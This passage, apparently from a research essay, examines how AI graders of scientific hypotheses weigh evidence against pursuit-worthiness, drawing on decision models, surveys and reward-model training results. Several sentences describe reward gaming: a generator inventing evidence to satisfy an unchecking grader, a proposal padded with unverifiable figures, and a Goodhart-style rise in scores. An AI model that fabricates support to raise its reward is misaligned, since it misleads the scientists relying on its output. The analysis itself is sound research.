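which means whenever p is greater than 0.05. A grader that put B at 15 per cent when the right figure was 6 per cent would still rank the two correctly. There is less room for error if the grader is wrong about two things at once. If B's probability and its gain if true are both half of the estimates, its net value is only 0.35 and A should come first.

Evidence also matters more for B than for A, because each percentage point of probability changes B's net value by 0.38 and A's by only 0.01. A pursuit-based grader must therefore still estimate probabilities, and these estimates matter most for ambitious hypotheses, where they are hardest to make.

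### When the two rankings agree

If every hypothesis has the same gain G if true, the same gain L if false, and the same cost c, then

net value = L − c + p × (G − L).

Only p differs between hypotheses, so ranking by net value gives the same order as ranking by probability, as long as G is larger than L. Some real tasks come close to meeting these conditions. A laboratory that screens thousands of similar compounds against one disease target pays about the same for each test, values most hits about equally and learns almost nothing from a miss. It should first test the compounds most likely to be hits, and a grader trained to judge support would be the right one to use.

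If L is larger than G, the order reverses, so the least probable hypothesis should come first. Nyrup shows more generally that, for a hypothesis scientists have neither accepted nor rejected, lowering its probability makes it more worth pursuing exactly when they can expect to gain more from pursuing it if it is false than if it is true.

Popper's preference for improbable theories makes sense if, as he thought, tests can refute a theory but never give sufficient reason to accept it. The probability of acceptance, Pr(acc), is then zero, so all the gains come from refutation, and a theory that is more likely to be false is better to test. Scientists who think that an experiment can also support a theory need not draw this conclusion.

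Something similar happens with hypotheses that scientists already accept. Confirming one again teaches them little, but refuting it would correct a mistake, so a new reason to doubt it is also a new reason to study it. This usually doesn't apply to a hypothesis that a language model has just written. Nobody believes it yet, so refuting it will normally teach people less than confirming it would. Other things being equal, higher support should therefore still count in a new hypothesis's favour.

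### Tests that may not settle the matter

Few real tests are decisive. Suppose B's test gives a clear answer with probability q, whether or not B is true, and that an inconclusive result teaches the laboratory nothing but still takes three weeks. B's net value is then

7.7q − 3.

If q is below about 0.51, A is the better choice. If q is below about 0.39, B is not worth testing at all. An exciting experiment that will probably give an ambiguous result can therefore be worth less than a dull one that gives a clear result.

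B's net value also depends on which answers its test misses. If the test always refutes a false hypothesis but detects a true one only half the time, B's net value falls to 1.7. If it always detects a true hypothesis but refutes a false one only half the time, the net value is 3.85. Most of B's expected gain comes from the possibility that it is true, so the laboratory should care more about failing to detect a true hypothesis.

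Misleading results are worse than inconclusive ones, and they are a particular problem for improbable hypotheses. Suppose a test always detects a true hypothesis but also gives a positive result for one false hypothesis in ten. About 1 per cent of positive results for hypotheses like A would be false, compared with 36 per cent for hypotheses like B and 83 per cent for hypotheses like C. The share is highest for hypotheses like C because most of them are false, which creates many more chances for a false positive.

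If wrongly accepting B would do harm worth 20 weeks, this error rate lowers B's net value from 4.7 to 2.83. The laboratory can recover some of that loss by repeating the test after a first positive result. The repeat adds about 0.7 weeks on average and raises the net value to 3.81 if the errors in the two tests are independent. A first positive result for an improbable hypothesis is often a good reason to keep pursuing it but not to accept it.

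### What a cheaper test changes

If someone finds a way to test C in one week instead of ten, its net value rises from −7.51 to 1.49 and it overtakes A, even though there is no new evidence about whether C is true. A grader that scores support would leave the ranking unchanged.

Curtis-Trudel and colleagues give a larger example. Scientists have 100 hypotheses that would all cost the same to pursue, and the first has the highest expected epistemic value. Then a new method makes the other 99 much cheaper to pursue. It may now be better to work on some of those 99, even though each one alone has a lower expected value than the first.

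They have in mind programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein from the sequence of its parts. Laboratory methods can take weeks or months to find one structure, while these programs can predict one accurately in seconds. A public database now holds more than 214 million AlphaFold predictions. Biologists generally treat the predictions as hypotheses that still need experiments, but even a fairly poor one can help them avoid a dead end. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues also warn that the ease of making predictions can make ideas look more worth pursuing than they are.

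A test can also be cheap because the equipment already exists. In the late 1980s, physicists tested for a proposed "fifth force", about 1 per cent as strong as gravity, that would act over distances of around a hundred metres. By the end of 1990 they regarded the idea as refuted, but some continued the experiments. Nyrup, drawing on work by Allan Franklin, explains that the apparatus was already running and the physicists could use it to improve their methods and look for other departures from Newton's law of gravity.

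A simple version of the decision model would score this work close to zero, because physicists had already rejected the hypothesis and did not expect to change their minds. The work's value came from its by-products, which the model counts only if an evaluator explicitly includes them in the gains.

Subtracting costs from gains also assumes that both can be measured on the same scale. The plant laboratory had to decide how many weeks a discovery was worth, and Nyrup doubts that time and knowledge can always be compared like this. One alternative is to divide the expected gain by the cost, much as Peirce did. But division gives absurd results when a project is likely to leave scientists worse informed. If the expected gain is −2, the ratio is −2 when the project takes one week and −0.5 when it takes four, so the project scores higher the longer it takes.

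Nyrup suggests it may be better to treat resources as a budget and choose the set of hypotheses with the highest expected epistemic value that fits within it. Suppose the laboratory has four weeks and the quicker test for C is available. Testing A and B has an expected gain of 9.6, while testing B and C has one of 10.19, so the laboratory should choose B and C. This method assumes that the gains add up, but it doesn't require anyone to decide how many weeks a piece of knowledge is worth.

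### A counterexample anyone can check

Mathematics has an extreme case of checking that takes little work. A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map always sends points that are very close together to different places. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, says that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map sends no two points to the same place, however far apart they are, and another polynomial map reverses it.

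In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the conjecture was false, in what Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes as a very casual post on X. He had found a counterexample with the company's AI model Fable. Terence Tao sets it out in full on his blog, in What's new's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). It is a map of three complex variables x, y and z whose determinant is −2 everywhere, and it sends the three points

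(0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2)

to the same place, (−1/4, 0, 0). The formula for the third coordinate, for example, is

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

For the second point this gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, and for the third −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0. The other two coordinates and the determinant take a little longer, but none of it needs advanced mathematics.

The map was hard to find. Its formulas have degree seven, so the determinant could have contained terms up to degree eighteen, and more than a thousand coefficients had to cancel for the determinant to be constant. Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find such a map.

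Before doing the calculation, a mathematician might reasonably have given the map very little chance of being a counterexample, because the conjecture had stood for more than eighty years and a casual post is weak evidence. A grader that scored the map by its evidence would probably have ranked it near the bottom. But the low probability hardly mattered, because people could check the map almost at once. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), which uses a program that checks every step of a proof, has the same date as the announcement.

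Suppose the mathematician had given the map one chance in a thousand of being a real counterexample, valued success at 100 weeks and failure at nothing, and needed 0.01 weeks, or about half an hour, to check it. The net value is 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09, well below the 0.9 for hypothesis A. But the expected gain per week of work is 10, compared with 1.9 for A. The mathematician should do the check first, since it would delay the test of A by only half an hour. Ranking by net value gives the wrong order here because it treats the two tasks as alternatives when there is time for both.

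A grader that can run a check this quick has no reason to estimate either support or pursuit-worthiness. The barley hypothesis can't be checked this quickly, because the plants need six weeks however fast the computer is. Even in mathematics, a claim can be quick to refute but not to prove. The Jacobian conjecture is still open in two dimensions. A single map could refute it there in an afternoon, but ruling out a thousand candidate counterexamples would not prove it.

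## Whether evidence-focused graders suppress useful conjecture

The plant laboratory would have tested the safe hypothesis A before the more valuable hypothesis B if it had ranked them by support. An automated grader could make the same choice thousands of times a day, and in training it could teach a generator to stop writing hypotheses like B. A critic of evidence-focused graders can argue for this worry in four steps:

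1. The grader gives higher scores to hypotheses with more support.
2. New hypotheses usually have less support than established ones.
3. Selecting or training for high scores moves a system's output towards whatever the grader scores highly.
4. Some of the hypotheses lost in this way were worth pursuing.

If all four claims are true, the grader suppresses useful conjecture. The claim about selection and training is close to a theorem. The other three are empirical claims about graders, scientists and hypotheses, and some of the best recent data count against the critic.

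### What scientists say they would pursue

A grader can reward evidential support even if it wasn't designed to. If scientists prefer to pursue probable hypotheses, a reward model trained on their choices will favour such hypotheses too.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, ran the largest survey on this. They contacted the scientists behind 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted each paper's puzzle and background facts, and 26 other models used these to propose hypotheses without seeing the scientists' own. Each scientist received five of the proposals, chosen to be as different from each other as possible, and rated each one for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue it. After careless responses were removed, 25,139 sets of ratings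 from 5,259 scientists remained.

Scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis was most closely related to how probable they thought it was. When a scientist rated one hypothesis a point more probable than another, and the other ratings were equal, willingness was 0.31 points higher on average. An extra point of feasibility added 0.13, and an extra point of novelty added 0.12. A hypothesis therefore needed about two and a half more points of novelty to make up for being one point less probable. The increase for an extra point of probability was about 0.33 in biology and medicine and 0.27 in social science. Scientists also preferred hypotheses similar to their own, and tended to rate these as more probable and less novel.

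The ratings don't quite support Bao and colleagues' conclusion that scientists are risk-averse. Under the decision model, higher support should normally count in favour of a new hypothesis. The survey also didn't ask how important each hypothesis would be if true, so the answers don't show whether scientists gave probability too much weight. They may have been turning down improbable hypotheses that would have taught them little anyway.

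The survey also calls for caution because the scientists knew that the hypotheses came from AI, and their willingness to pursue them may partly reflect what equipment they had. More highly cited scientists were slightly less willing to pursue the hypotheses, although they did not rate them as any less novel, feasible or probable, so a reward model's standards would depend a little on whose answers it learned from. The survey gives good reason to expect that a grader trained on scientists' preferences will favour well-supported hypotheses, but much weaker reason to think that this is a mistake. Novelty also raised willingness, so such a grader would not reward support alone.

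### Judges that accept almost everything

Bao and colleagues also gave the hypotheses to three language-model judges, with the same instructions and nine-point scale as the scientists. The judges were too lenient, placing nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists gave weak ideas very low scores. When the researchers explicitly encouraged the judges to use extreme scores, the standard deviation of their ratings rose by only 0.33 points. None of the hypotheses came with test results, so if the judges were suppressing conjectures for lack of evidence, they should have scored these harshly.

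Two of the judges, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also rated the models' hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. DeepSeek R1's average novelty scores were 7.30 for the models and 6.20 for the authors, and Gemini's were 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists' ratings don't support such a gap. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) reports a related pattern, in which models settle on "medium novelty" even when their own reasoning points to a different verdict.

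If a system used judges like these and showed scientists every hypothesis that scored above the midpoint, it would filter out hardly any conjectures. The scientists would instead get a long list of weak ideas. So the critic's argument doesn't describe these judges well, though all three date from 2025 and newer models may be stricter.

Leniency protects conjectures only when a system uses a fixed cut-off. Tournaments and best-of-N selection use the order of the scores, so conjectures would always lose to safe claims if a judge scored them lower, even if all its scores fell between 6 and 7. The judges' rankings were also unreliable. No judge's scores had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality, and when the judges compared two hypotheses, their choices changed with logically equivalent rewordings of the question.

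Bao and colleagues then trained a reward model on the scientists' ratings, using the Bradley–Terry objective with an extra term for the gap between the two ratings. On new pairs of biology hypotheses, the model picked the one the scientist had rated higher 69 per cent of the time for novelty, 62 per cent for feasibility and 67 per cent for probability. The best existing reward models scored close to 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing.

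For comparison, the researchers estimated that independent reviewers agree about 61 per cent of the time on which of two submissions is better. That estimate comes from 26,731 conference submissions, a different task from rating hypotheses about one's own paper, so it doesn't show that the model judges hypotheses better than a human reviewer would. The reward model is still useful here because it scores novelty, feasibility and probability separately. A developer using it would have to decide how much each score counts, so a grader that rewarded only probability would be the result of that decision, not of the training data.

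### Does a new hypothesis have to be improbable?

An untested hypothesis usually has less support than a claim that has survived many tests, but what people already know can still support it, as Mercury's orbit supported general relativity. An assistant's users usually want it to choose among untested hypotheses rather than between a conjecture and a textbook fact. Within that group, more novel hypotheses aren't necessarily less probable.

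The survey contains a small test of this. Bao and colleagues trained one version of their model only on ratings of probability. If novel hypotheses had usually seemed less probable, this version should have picked the more novel of two hypotheses less than half the time. It picked the more novel one 52 per cent of the time in chemistry, 57 per cent in social science, 61 per cent in medicine and 62 per cent in biology.

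This may be partly a halo effect, since a scientist who likes a hypothesis may rate it highly on everything. The hypotheses also all answered puzzles from existing papers, so few can have been very radical. The result still counts against the assumption that a grader which rewards probability must penalise novelty. The critic's claim is much more likely to hold when a grader compares conjectures with restatements of known results, which a generator can start to produce if its prompt doesn't rule them out.

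### How selection and training change the mix

The effect is easiest to see in best-of-N selection. Suppose half of a generator's outputs are conjectures, half are safe claims, and the grader always scores the safe claims higher. If the grader picks the best of seven outputs, it picks a conjecture only when all seven are conjectures, which has a probability of 0.5⁷, or 1 in 128.

Training usually has a gentler effect, because developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The generator then learns to maximise

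average reward − β × KL.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new mix of outputs differs from the original mix, and β sets the size of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the standard derivation of the best mix. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another cannot raise the total. Differentiating shows that the quantity

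reward − β × log(new share / original share)

must then be the same for every output. Rearranging gives

new share ∝ original share × exp(reward / β),

where the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Each output keeps its original share, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose the reward equals the probability that a hypothesis is true. Conjectures have a probability of 0.15 and safe claims 0.9, each kind starts with half of the output, and β is 0.25. The factor is exp(0.15/0.25) = 1.82 for conjectures and exp(0.9/0.25) = 36.6 for safe claims. The new share of conjectures is

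1.82 / (1.82 + 36.6) = 0.047,

so they fall from 50 per cent of the output to about 5 per cent.

The result depends heavily on β and on how far apart the grader scores conjectures and safe claims. In the table, the second grader also ranks every conjecture below every safe claim, but it bunches its scores as the judges in the survey did.

| β | Share of conjectures if the scores are 0.15 and 0.9 | Share of conjectures if the scores are 0.65 and 0.75 |
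|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 45% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.06% | 27% |

A grader whose scores are close together therefore does much less damage in this kind of training than in best-of-N selection. This advantage can be lost with GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, because it normally rescales the scores within each group of outputs, which enlarges small differences.

The formula describes the ideal mix, and real training can miss it in either direction. A developer may stop training early, which leaves more conjectures. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses rewards that only mark an output as valid or invalid, and predicts that a small β can drive a model towards ever fewer different outputs when it cannot represent the ideal mix. Conjectures could then vanish along with most of the safe claims.

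*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to maximising average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each output's reward by its current probability, so that the output's share becomes proportional to its reward. With no penalty, ordinary training would in theory eliminate the conjectures in the example, while the proposed method would leave them a share of 0.15/(0.15 + 0.9), or about 14 per cent.

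The mathematics does not inherently favour caution. If the grader gave conjectures 0.9 and safe claims 0.15, the same training would raise conjectures to 95 per cent of the output. The generator can also raise its score without giving up on conjectures. It can search for real evidence and add it to the proposal, as a defender of evidence-based grading would hope, or it can invent evidence if the grader doesn't check.

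### What the lost conjectures were worth

In the example, training raises the share of outputs that are true from 53 per cent to 86 per cent, but it reduces the number of true conjectures per hundred outputs from 7.5 to 0.7. A developer who tracked only accuracy would not notice this drop. The true outputs that replace those conjectures are mostly things scientists already knew.

The loss may still be harmless. A system that writes 10,000 hypotheses overnight would produce about 470 conjectures after this training, far more than a laboratory can test. The harm is serious if the same grader also ranks the list, because it will put the conjectures at the bottom, where no scientist will read them. Ranking the final list by a different criterion would recover some of them.

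Which conjectures the grader removes also matters. If they are like hypothesis B, most deserved a test. Many wild ideas don't deserve one, and a grader that removes those saves people time. To know which kind a grader removes, someone would have to follow up the hypotheses it rejected, and hardly anyone does this for human reviewers either.

Human reviewers seem to mark down very novel proposals. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 short proposals to each of 142 evaluators, who scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them, for a total of 2,130 scores. The researchers measured a proposal's novelty by counting how many pairs of its subject keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature.

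The most novel proposal scored an estimated 2.67 points lower than the least novel, a gap of about one standard deviation. Most of the drop came from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score. The estimate uses only 689 of the scores because the researchers lacked background information on applicants from outside the school. They assigned evaluators at random but could not randomize novelty, so some other feature of the novel proposals might explain part of the gap.

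The evaluators in this experiment rated each proposal's likely impact on patients, care or research, not the evidence for it. They still gave the most novel ideas lower scores, which suggests that a grader trained on human judgements of promise could penalise novelty in much the same way. Boudreau and colleagues think reviewers misread ideas that fall outside familiar patterns, but they cannot rule out that very novel proposals turn out worse on average, in which case the lower scores were fair.

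The citation record of novel papers gives some support to both sides. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, tracked citations to 1,056,936 research articles published in 2001. They describe novel research as "high risk/high gain" because its results vary more and it more often has a very large impact. Recognition tends to come late, so measures based on the first few years of citations undervalue novel work, and a grader trained on those citations would learn the same error. But many novel papers had little impact, so a reviewer who expected a typical one to disappoint would often have been right.

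Reviewers' scores may also be too imprecise to pick out the best conjectures. An earlier analysis of grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) found that projects with better review scores earned more citations. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the data for 102,740 grants that had scored in the best fifth and found that, within that group, scores were a poor guide to which projects would be productive. Both findings can be correct, because a trend across a hundred thousand grants may be far too weak to choose between two of them. The data cover only funded projects, so they cannot show what the rejected ones would have found.

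### Narrow output without an evidence-focused grader

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) gives a reason not to blame the grader when an AI system produces cautious hypotheses. They generated 219,655 research ideas with five systems and five language models, starting each time from a set of five published papers. All the systems had instructions to be novel. One was told to produce ideas "unlike anything seen before", and Tang and Yang's version of Co-Scientist ranked hypotheses by novelty, significance, feasibility and testability.

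The AI ideas were still conservative. Tang and Yang converted ideas and papers into numerical representations of their meaning and measured the distances between them. On average, the AI ideas were 0.322 from their starting papers, while later human papers citing the same work were 0.410 away. The AI ideas were also more similar to each other than human papers in the same area were.

The simplest of the five systems asked a model for one idea, with no critique or ranking. Its ideas stayed closest to the starting papers, at 0.265, compared with 0.328 for Co-Scientist and 0.382 for the system with the most emphatic instructions. The comparison does not isolate the effect of grading, because the systems differed in other ways, such as whether they could search for more papers. But it suggests that the caution comes mainly from the language models, and that criticism and ranking may reduce it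 a little, at least when they reward novelty.

Bao and colleagues also found that models propose fewer null hypotheses than human authors do. A null hypothesis, in their sense, is a bet that an expected effect does not exist, for example that a popular supplement does nothing for memory. Human authors proposed one in only 0.8 per cent of papers, and every model did so much less often. For 90.6 per cent of the papers that did propose a null hypothesis, none of the models proposed one. Such hypotheses can be well worth pursuing, because a field may waste years on an effect that isn't there.

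Language models hardly ever propose null hypotheses, more likely because of the text they learn from than because of reward models, since scientists seldom publish studies that found no effect. Developers use reward models to make chatbots agreeable, but apply them only after a model has learned from a large body of text. If reward models were the cause, versions from before that stage should propose more null hypotheses, but Bao and colleagues found that they did not do so consistently. Removing an evidence-focused grader would not restore hypotheses that the generator rarely writes.

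The survey also found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, proposed hypotheses about as diverse as those of human authors. Developers train these models with a lot of reinforcement learning, mostly on problems with checkable answers. Heavy training for correctness in mathematics and code evidently doesn't have to make a model's scientific hypotheses all alike, but rewarding the hypotheses themselves for being probable could have a different effect.

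### Experiments that change what the grader rewards

The most direct test would be to train two copies of a generator, one with a grader that rewards evidential support and the other with a grader that rewards pursuit-worthiness, and compare their conjectures. No published experiment appears to have done this, but a few come close.

In *LDC*, Li, Jing and colleagues (2024) trained a generator of machine-learning ideas with separate reward models for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness. Effectiveness, the closest of the three to evidential support, was defined as the likelihood that an idea will achieve its intended outcome. Its training labels came mainly from papers' experimental results. The researchers also added controls that let them emphasise one quality at a time. GPT-4, with access to related papers, then scored the ideas.

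| Quality emphasised | Novelty | Feasibility | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Novelty | 6.3 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| Feasibility | 5.1 | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| Effectiveness | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

Emphasizing effectiveness left the ideas' novelty at 5.4, although the critic would expect it to fall. Emphasizing feasibility lowered novelty slightly. Raising the novelty control's weight from 1 to 4 produced a clearer trade-off, with novelty rising from 6.4 to 7.3 and feasibility falling from 6.1 to 4.9.

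This is mild evidence against the suppression argument. An idea for a machine-learning method can be both new and likely to work, whereas a claim about nature gets most of its support from tests that others have already done. An average novelty score could also hide the loss of the few boldest ideas, the ones the critic cares about.

Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, rewarded proposals for distance from earlier work, feasibility and relevance. Before training, a judge model rated the generator's proposals more original than a reconstructed version of a funded project in 2.5 per cent of comparisons. After training, it did so in 56 per cent, and the proposals covered a wider range of research approaches. So reinforcement learning can broaden a generator's output if the reward encourages it, as the exponential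 formula would predict. The increase in originality was to be expected, however, because the test measured something close to what the training had rewarded.

Kargupta and colleagues also tried a second reward, which added points for intermediate steps that explored new directions. Originality rose a little further, to 62 per cent, but the range of approaches narrowed and predicted citations fell. Small changes in a reward can evidently affect both how many unusual ideas a generator produces and which ones.

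Two other experiments changed the feedback, but neither included a grader that scored evidential support. *TIGER* (2026) trains a generator to match a particular researcher's taste and subtracts points for weaknesses such as low novelty or poor feasibility. It compares versions with and without the taste reward and the quality judge. *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?* (2026) gave a model several kinds of criticism while it revised its ideas. Telling the model how far its ideas had moved made them move further. None of the criticism brought the ideas closer to the papers that scientists went on to write, so a grader that makes conjectures bolder will not necessarily make them better.

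A direct experiment would not be very hard to run. The two graders should apply the same check for invented sources, so that any difference comes from how they treat support. A third copy of the generator, with no further training, would show how cautious the model was to begin with. Scientists should judge the hypotheses without knowing which version wrote each one, because language models are poor substitutes for human judges. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) found that small changes to a prompt can greatly change how accurately language models judge novelty, especially for ideas written by a model, and Xin and colleagues also call such judging unreliable.

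The researchers would then have to test some of the conjectures that the support grader had rejected, preferably in a field where tests take only hours. If about 15 per cent of the rejected conjectures are true, testing a random sample of 100 would estimate that share to within about seven percentage points.

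## What graders of research ideas reward today and how well they judge

Few current graders of research ideas score only the evidence for an idea. Most reward novelty, feasibility and similar qualities, or predict how reviewers and later authors will receive the finished paper. The argument that evidence-focused graders suppress conjecture therefore applies mostly to graders people might build in the future. But a grader can ignore evidence and still judge pursuit-worthiness poorly. Some graders score promise, meaning the features of a hypothesis that favor pursuing it, while others score a proxy that is easier to measure, such as citations.

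### Scores for novelty and feasibility

The simplest design is a rubric. A developer lists some qualities, a language model scores each idea on them, and a program combines the scores. *FlowPIE* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system whose reward combines novelty and feasibility. The system first searches 16,050 patents, looking more often near those that have led to high-scoring ideas. It then improves its ideas over several generations by merging pairs, sometimes adding material from an unrelated technical field, and keeping the high scorers.

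Novelty and feasibility are both kinds of promise, and neither depends on whether an idea is likely to be right. Doctoral students in computer science rated a sample of the ideas, and the reward correlated fairly well with their average ratings, at 0.60 for novelty and 0.87 for feasibility. The students' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.49 for novelty and 0.54 for feasibility. The gap doesn't show that the reward is a better judge than a student, because an average of several people's ratings is less noisy than one person's and so easier to predict.

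The reward seems less reliable for ideas that the system has selected for scoring well on it. The final ideas averaged 0.76 on the reward, compared with 0.62 for an older system called SCIPIP. The students' average ratings were closer, at 0.39 and 0.34, and they rated SCIPIP's ideas very slightly more feasible. On a second benchmark, of biomedical papers, a different language model ranked the generated ideas alongside the published one. As the ideas evolved, the share ranked above the published idea for novelty rose from 75 to 83 per cent, while the share ranked above it for feasibility fell from 14 to 11 per cent. The system's reward rose in all eight of the benchmark's fields. This may be a mild case of Goodhart's law, or the two models may assess feasibility differently.

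Kargupta and colleagues used a reward that also scores promise. It gives equal weight to distance from earlier work (which they call precedence), feasibility and relevance. A language model splits each proposal into its separate ideas and scores them from 1 to 5, comparing each idea with one retrieved paper for precedence and feasibility. The proposal's precedence and relevance are averages over its ideas, but its feasibility is the lowest score of any phase, because one impossible phase can ruin a project.

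Taking the lowest feasibility score is sensible, but weighting the three criteria equally partly undoes it, because novelty can then make up for infeasibility. A proposal that scores 5 for precedence, 1 ("not feasible") for feasibility and 5 for relevance averages 3.67, and beats one that scores 3, 4 and 3, which averages 3.33. The decision model instead multiplies the value of an answer by the chance of getting it, so a test that nobody can run is worth almost nothing, however novel the hypothesis.

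The larger of the two models trained on this reward beat the reconstructed funded projects on originality in 69 per cent of comparisons, compared with 56 per cent for the smaller one. On impact, measured by predicted citations, the larger model won 33 per cent, up from about 1 per cent before training. Two researchers judged only 33 comparisons, and the automated judges agreed with them 77 per cent of the time on impact and 72 per cent on originality.

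None of the three scores measures whether a proposal's claims are supported. Kargupta and colleagues found that one proposal contained precise figures for improved learning that nobody could verify. It proposed a study of online lectures that nobody had run, and it came from the version of the model that was also rewarded for its intermediate steps. The judge is instructed to penalise vague ideas when scoring feasibility, so invented detail might even help a proposal.

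### Tournaments with mixed criteria

Google's Co-Scientist grades hypotheses on both support and promise. Gottweis and colleagues list five default criteria. Plausibility concerns support, especially because the system reviews the published evidence first. Novelty and testability are kinds of promise. Fit with the scientist's goal helps make a hypothesis worth pursuing for that scientist, and safety limits what anyone should pursue.

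The criteria have no stated weights. If one hypothesis is more plausible and the other is more novel, the result depends on how the language model comparing them weighs the two qualities, and that weighting may vary from pair to pair. A developer could estimate the implied weights by rewriting hypotheses so that only one quality changes, then counting how often the verdict changes.

The final Elo rating hides these decisions. The standard Elo formula gives the expected share of wins as

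1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the difference between the two ratings. This is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units. A hypothesis rated 1300 should beat one rated 1200 about 64 per cent of the time, but the number doesn't show whether it wins by being likelier or bolder. A scientist who wants probable hypotheses and one who wants ambitious ones would see the same ranking unless one of them changed the criteria.

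### Predicted citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a judge called SciJudge to predict which of two papers has more citations. They made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers, matched by field and date so that the judge couldn't succeed by always choosing the older paper or the one from the more heavily cited field. Its input is limited to titles, abstracts and publication dates. During training, it generates reasoning and a choice for each pair, and receives a reward of 1 if the choice is right and 0 if it is wrong.

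The larger SciJudge model chose correctly in 82.7 per cent of test pairs, compared with 69.7 per cent before training and 81.6 per cent for GPT-5.4, a much more general model. It did just as well on papers from 2025, which were newer than its training data. So an abstract is a fairly good guide to which of two papers has more citations, at least when the gap is clear.

Tong and colleagues then used the judge to train a generator of ideas. For each starting paper, the generator writes a group of follow-up ideas, and the judge compares every idea with every other. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. In a group of four, with no circular results, the rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The average is always one half, however good or bad the ideas are, so the best of a bad group gets full reward, and a high reward doesn't show that an idea is good enough to test. Training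 can still improve the generator, because ideas like the winners become more common and the competition gets harder.

Tong and colleagues define an idea's potential impact as the total citations that its paper can expect, which is a proxy for impact. In one of their examples, the judge correctly favours a paper on an optimisation algorithm over one on producing training data, partly because such algorithms stay useful for longer in a fast-moving field. This is a sensible forecast of what other researchers will use, which is relevant to the value of the work. But it doesn't measure what resources the project would need or how likely it was to succeed when it began.

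### Updating beliefs from the literature

Duan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Bayes-Entropy Collaborative Driven Agents for Research Hypotheses Generation and Optimization*, built a system called HypoAgents that holds a degree of belief in each of several rival hypotheses. The starting belief comes from scores for novelty, N, relevance, R, and feasibility, F:

starting belief = (αN + βR + γF) / (the total of this sum over all the hypotheses).

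The weights α, β and γ add up to 1. The system then retrieves passages from earlier papers, and a language model estimates how likely each passage would be if the hypothesis were true. A passage counts as zero if it contains no method that supports or tests the hypothesis. The average over the passages is the likelihood, L, and

new belief = (L × old belief) / (the total of L × old belief over all the hypotheses).

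The second formula has the form of Bayes' theorem, but its starting belief measures promise rather than probability. Suppose a familiar hypothesis scores 0.2 for novelty, 0.9 for relevance and 0.9 for feasibility, while a bold one scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. With equal weights, the starting beliefs are 45 per cent for the familiar hypothesis and 55 per cent for the bold one, which is ahead only because it is more novel. If the likelihoods from the literature are 0.8 and 0.4, the beliefs become 62.5 and 37.5 per cent.

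The system repeats this for several rounds. If it retrieved the same passages for the same two hypotheses in the next round, it would count that evidence again, and belief in the bold one would fall to 23 per cent with no new evidence. Promise affects the starting point, but support has more influence with each round.

Between rounds, HypoAgents rewrites the hypotheses it is most uncertain about. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

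entropy = −B log₂ B − (1 − B) log₂ (1 − B),

where B is the belief in a hypothesis. Entropy is highest, at 1, when B is 0.5. This gives some protection to hypotheses with mixed evidence, because the system works on them instead of discarding them. But a conjecture with a belief of 0.05 has an entropy of only 0.29. That is below even the lowest threshold Duan and colleagues tried, 0.3, so the system would stop improving it.

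In tests on 100 research questions from machine learning, the hypotheses gained 116 Elo points on average over 12 rounds and finished 18 points above the abstracts of the real papers. That lead means winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. A language model judged the comparisons, so the result is better evidence that the hypotheses became more appealing to such a judge than that they became more likely to be true or more worth testing.

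### Surprise as a reward

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) rewards a hypothesis when testing it changes a language model's estimate of whether it is true. The system receives a dataset but no research question. It proposes hypotheses, writes code to test each one against the data, and uses the results to choose what to explore next.

To measure the change, the system asks the model n times whether the hypothesis is true and counts the yes answers, k₁. It then runs the analysis, shows the model the results, asks n more times and counts the yes answers again, k₂. It represents each state of belief by a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible every probability between 0 and 1 is:

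- before the test: Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁)
- after the test: Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + 2n − k₁ − k₂)

The mean of Beta(a, b) is a / (a + b). Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two curves, which is large when the test has moved the belief a long way. The system counts a result as surprising only if the mean also crosses 0.5, so that the model has changed sides. With n = 10, four possible cases are:

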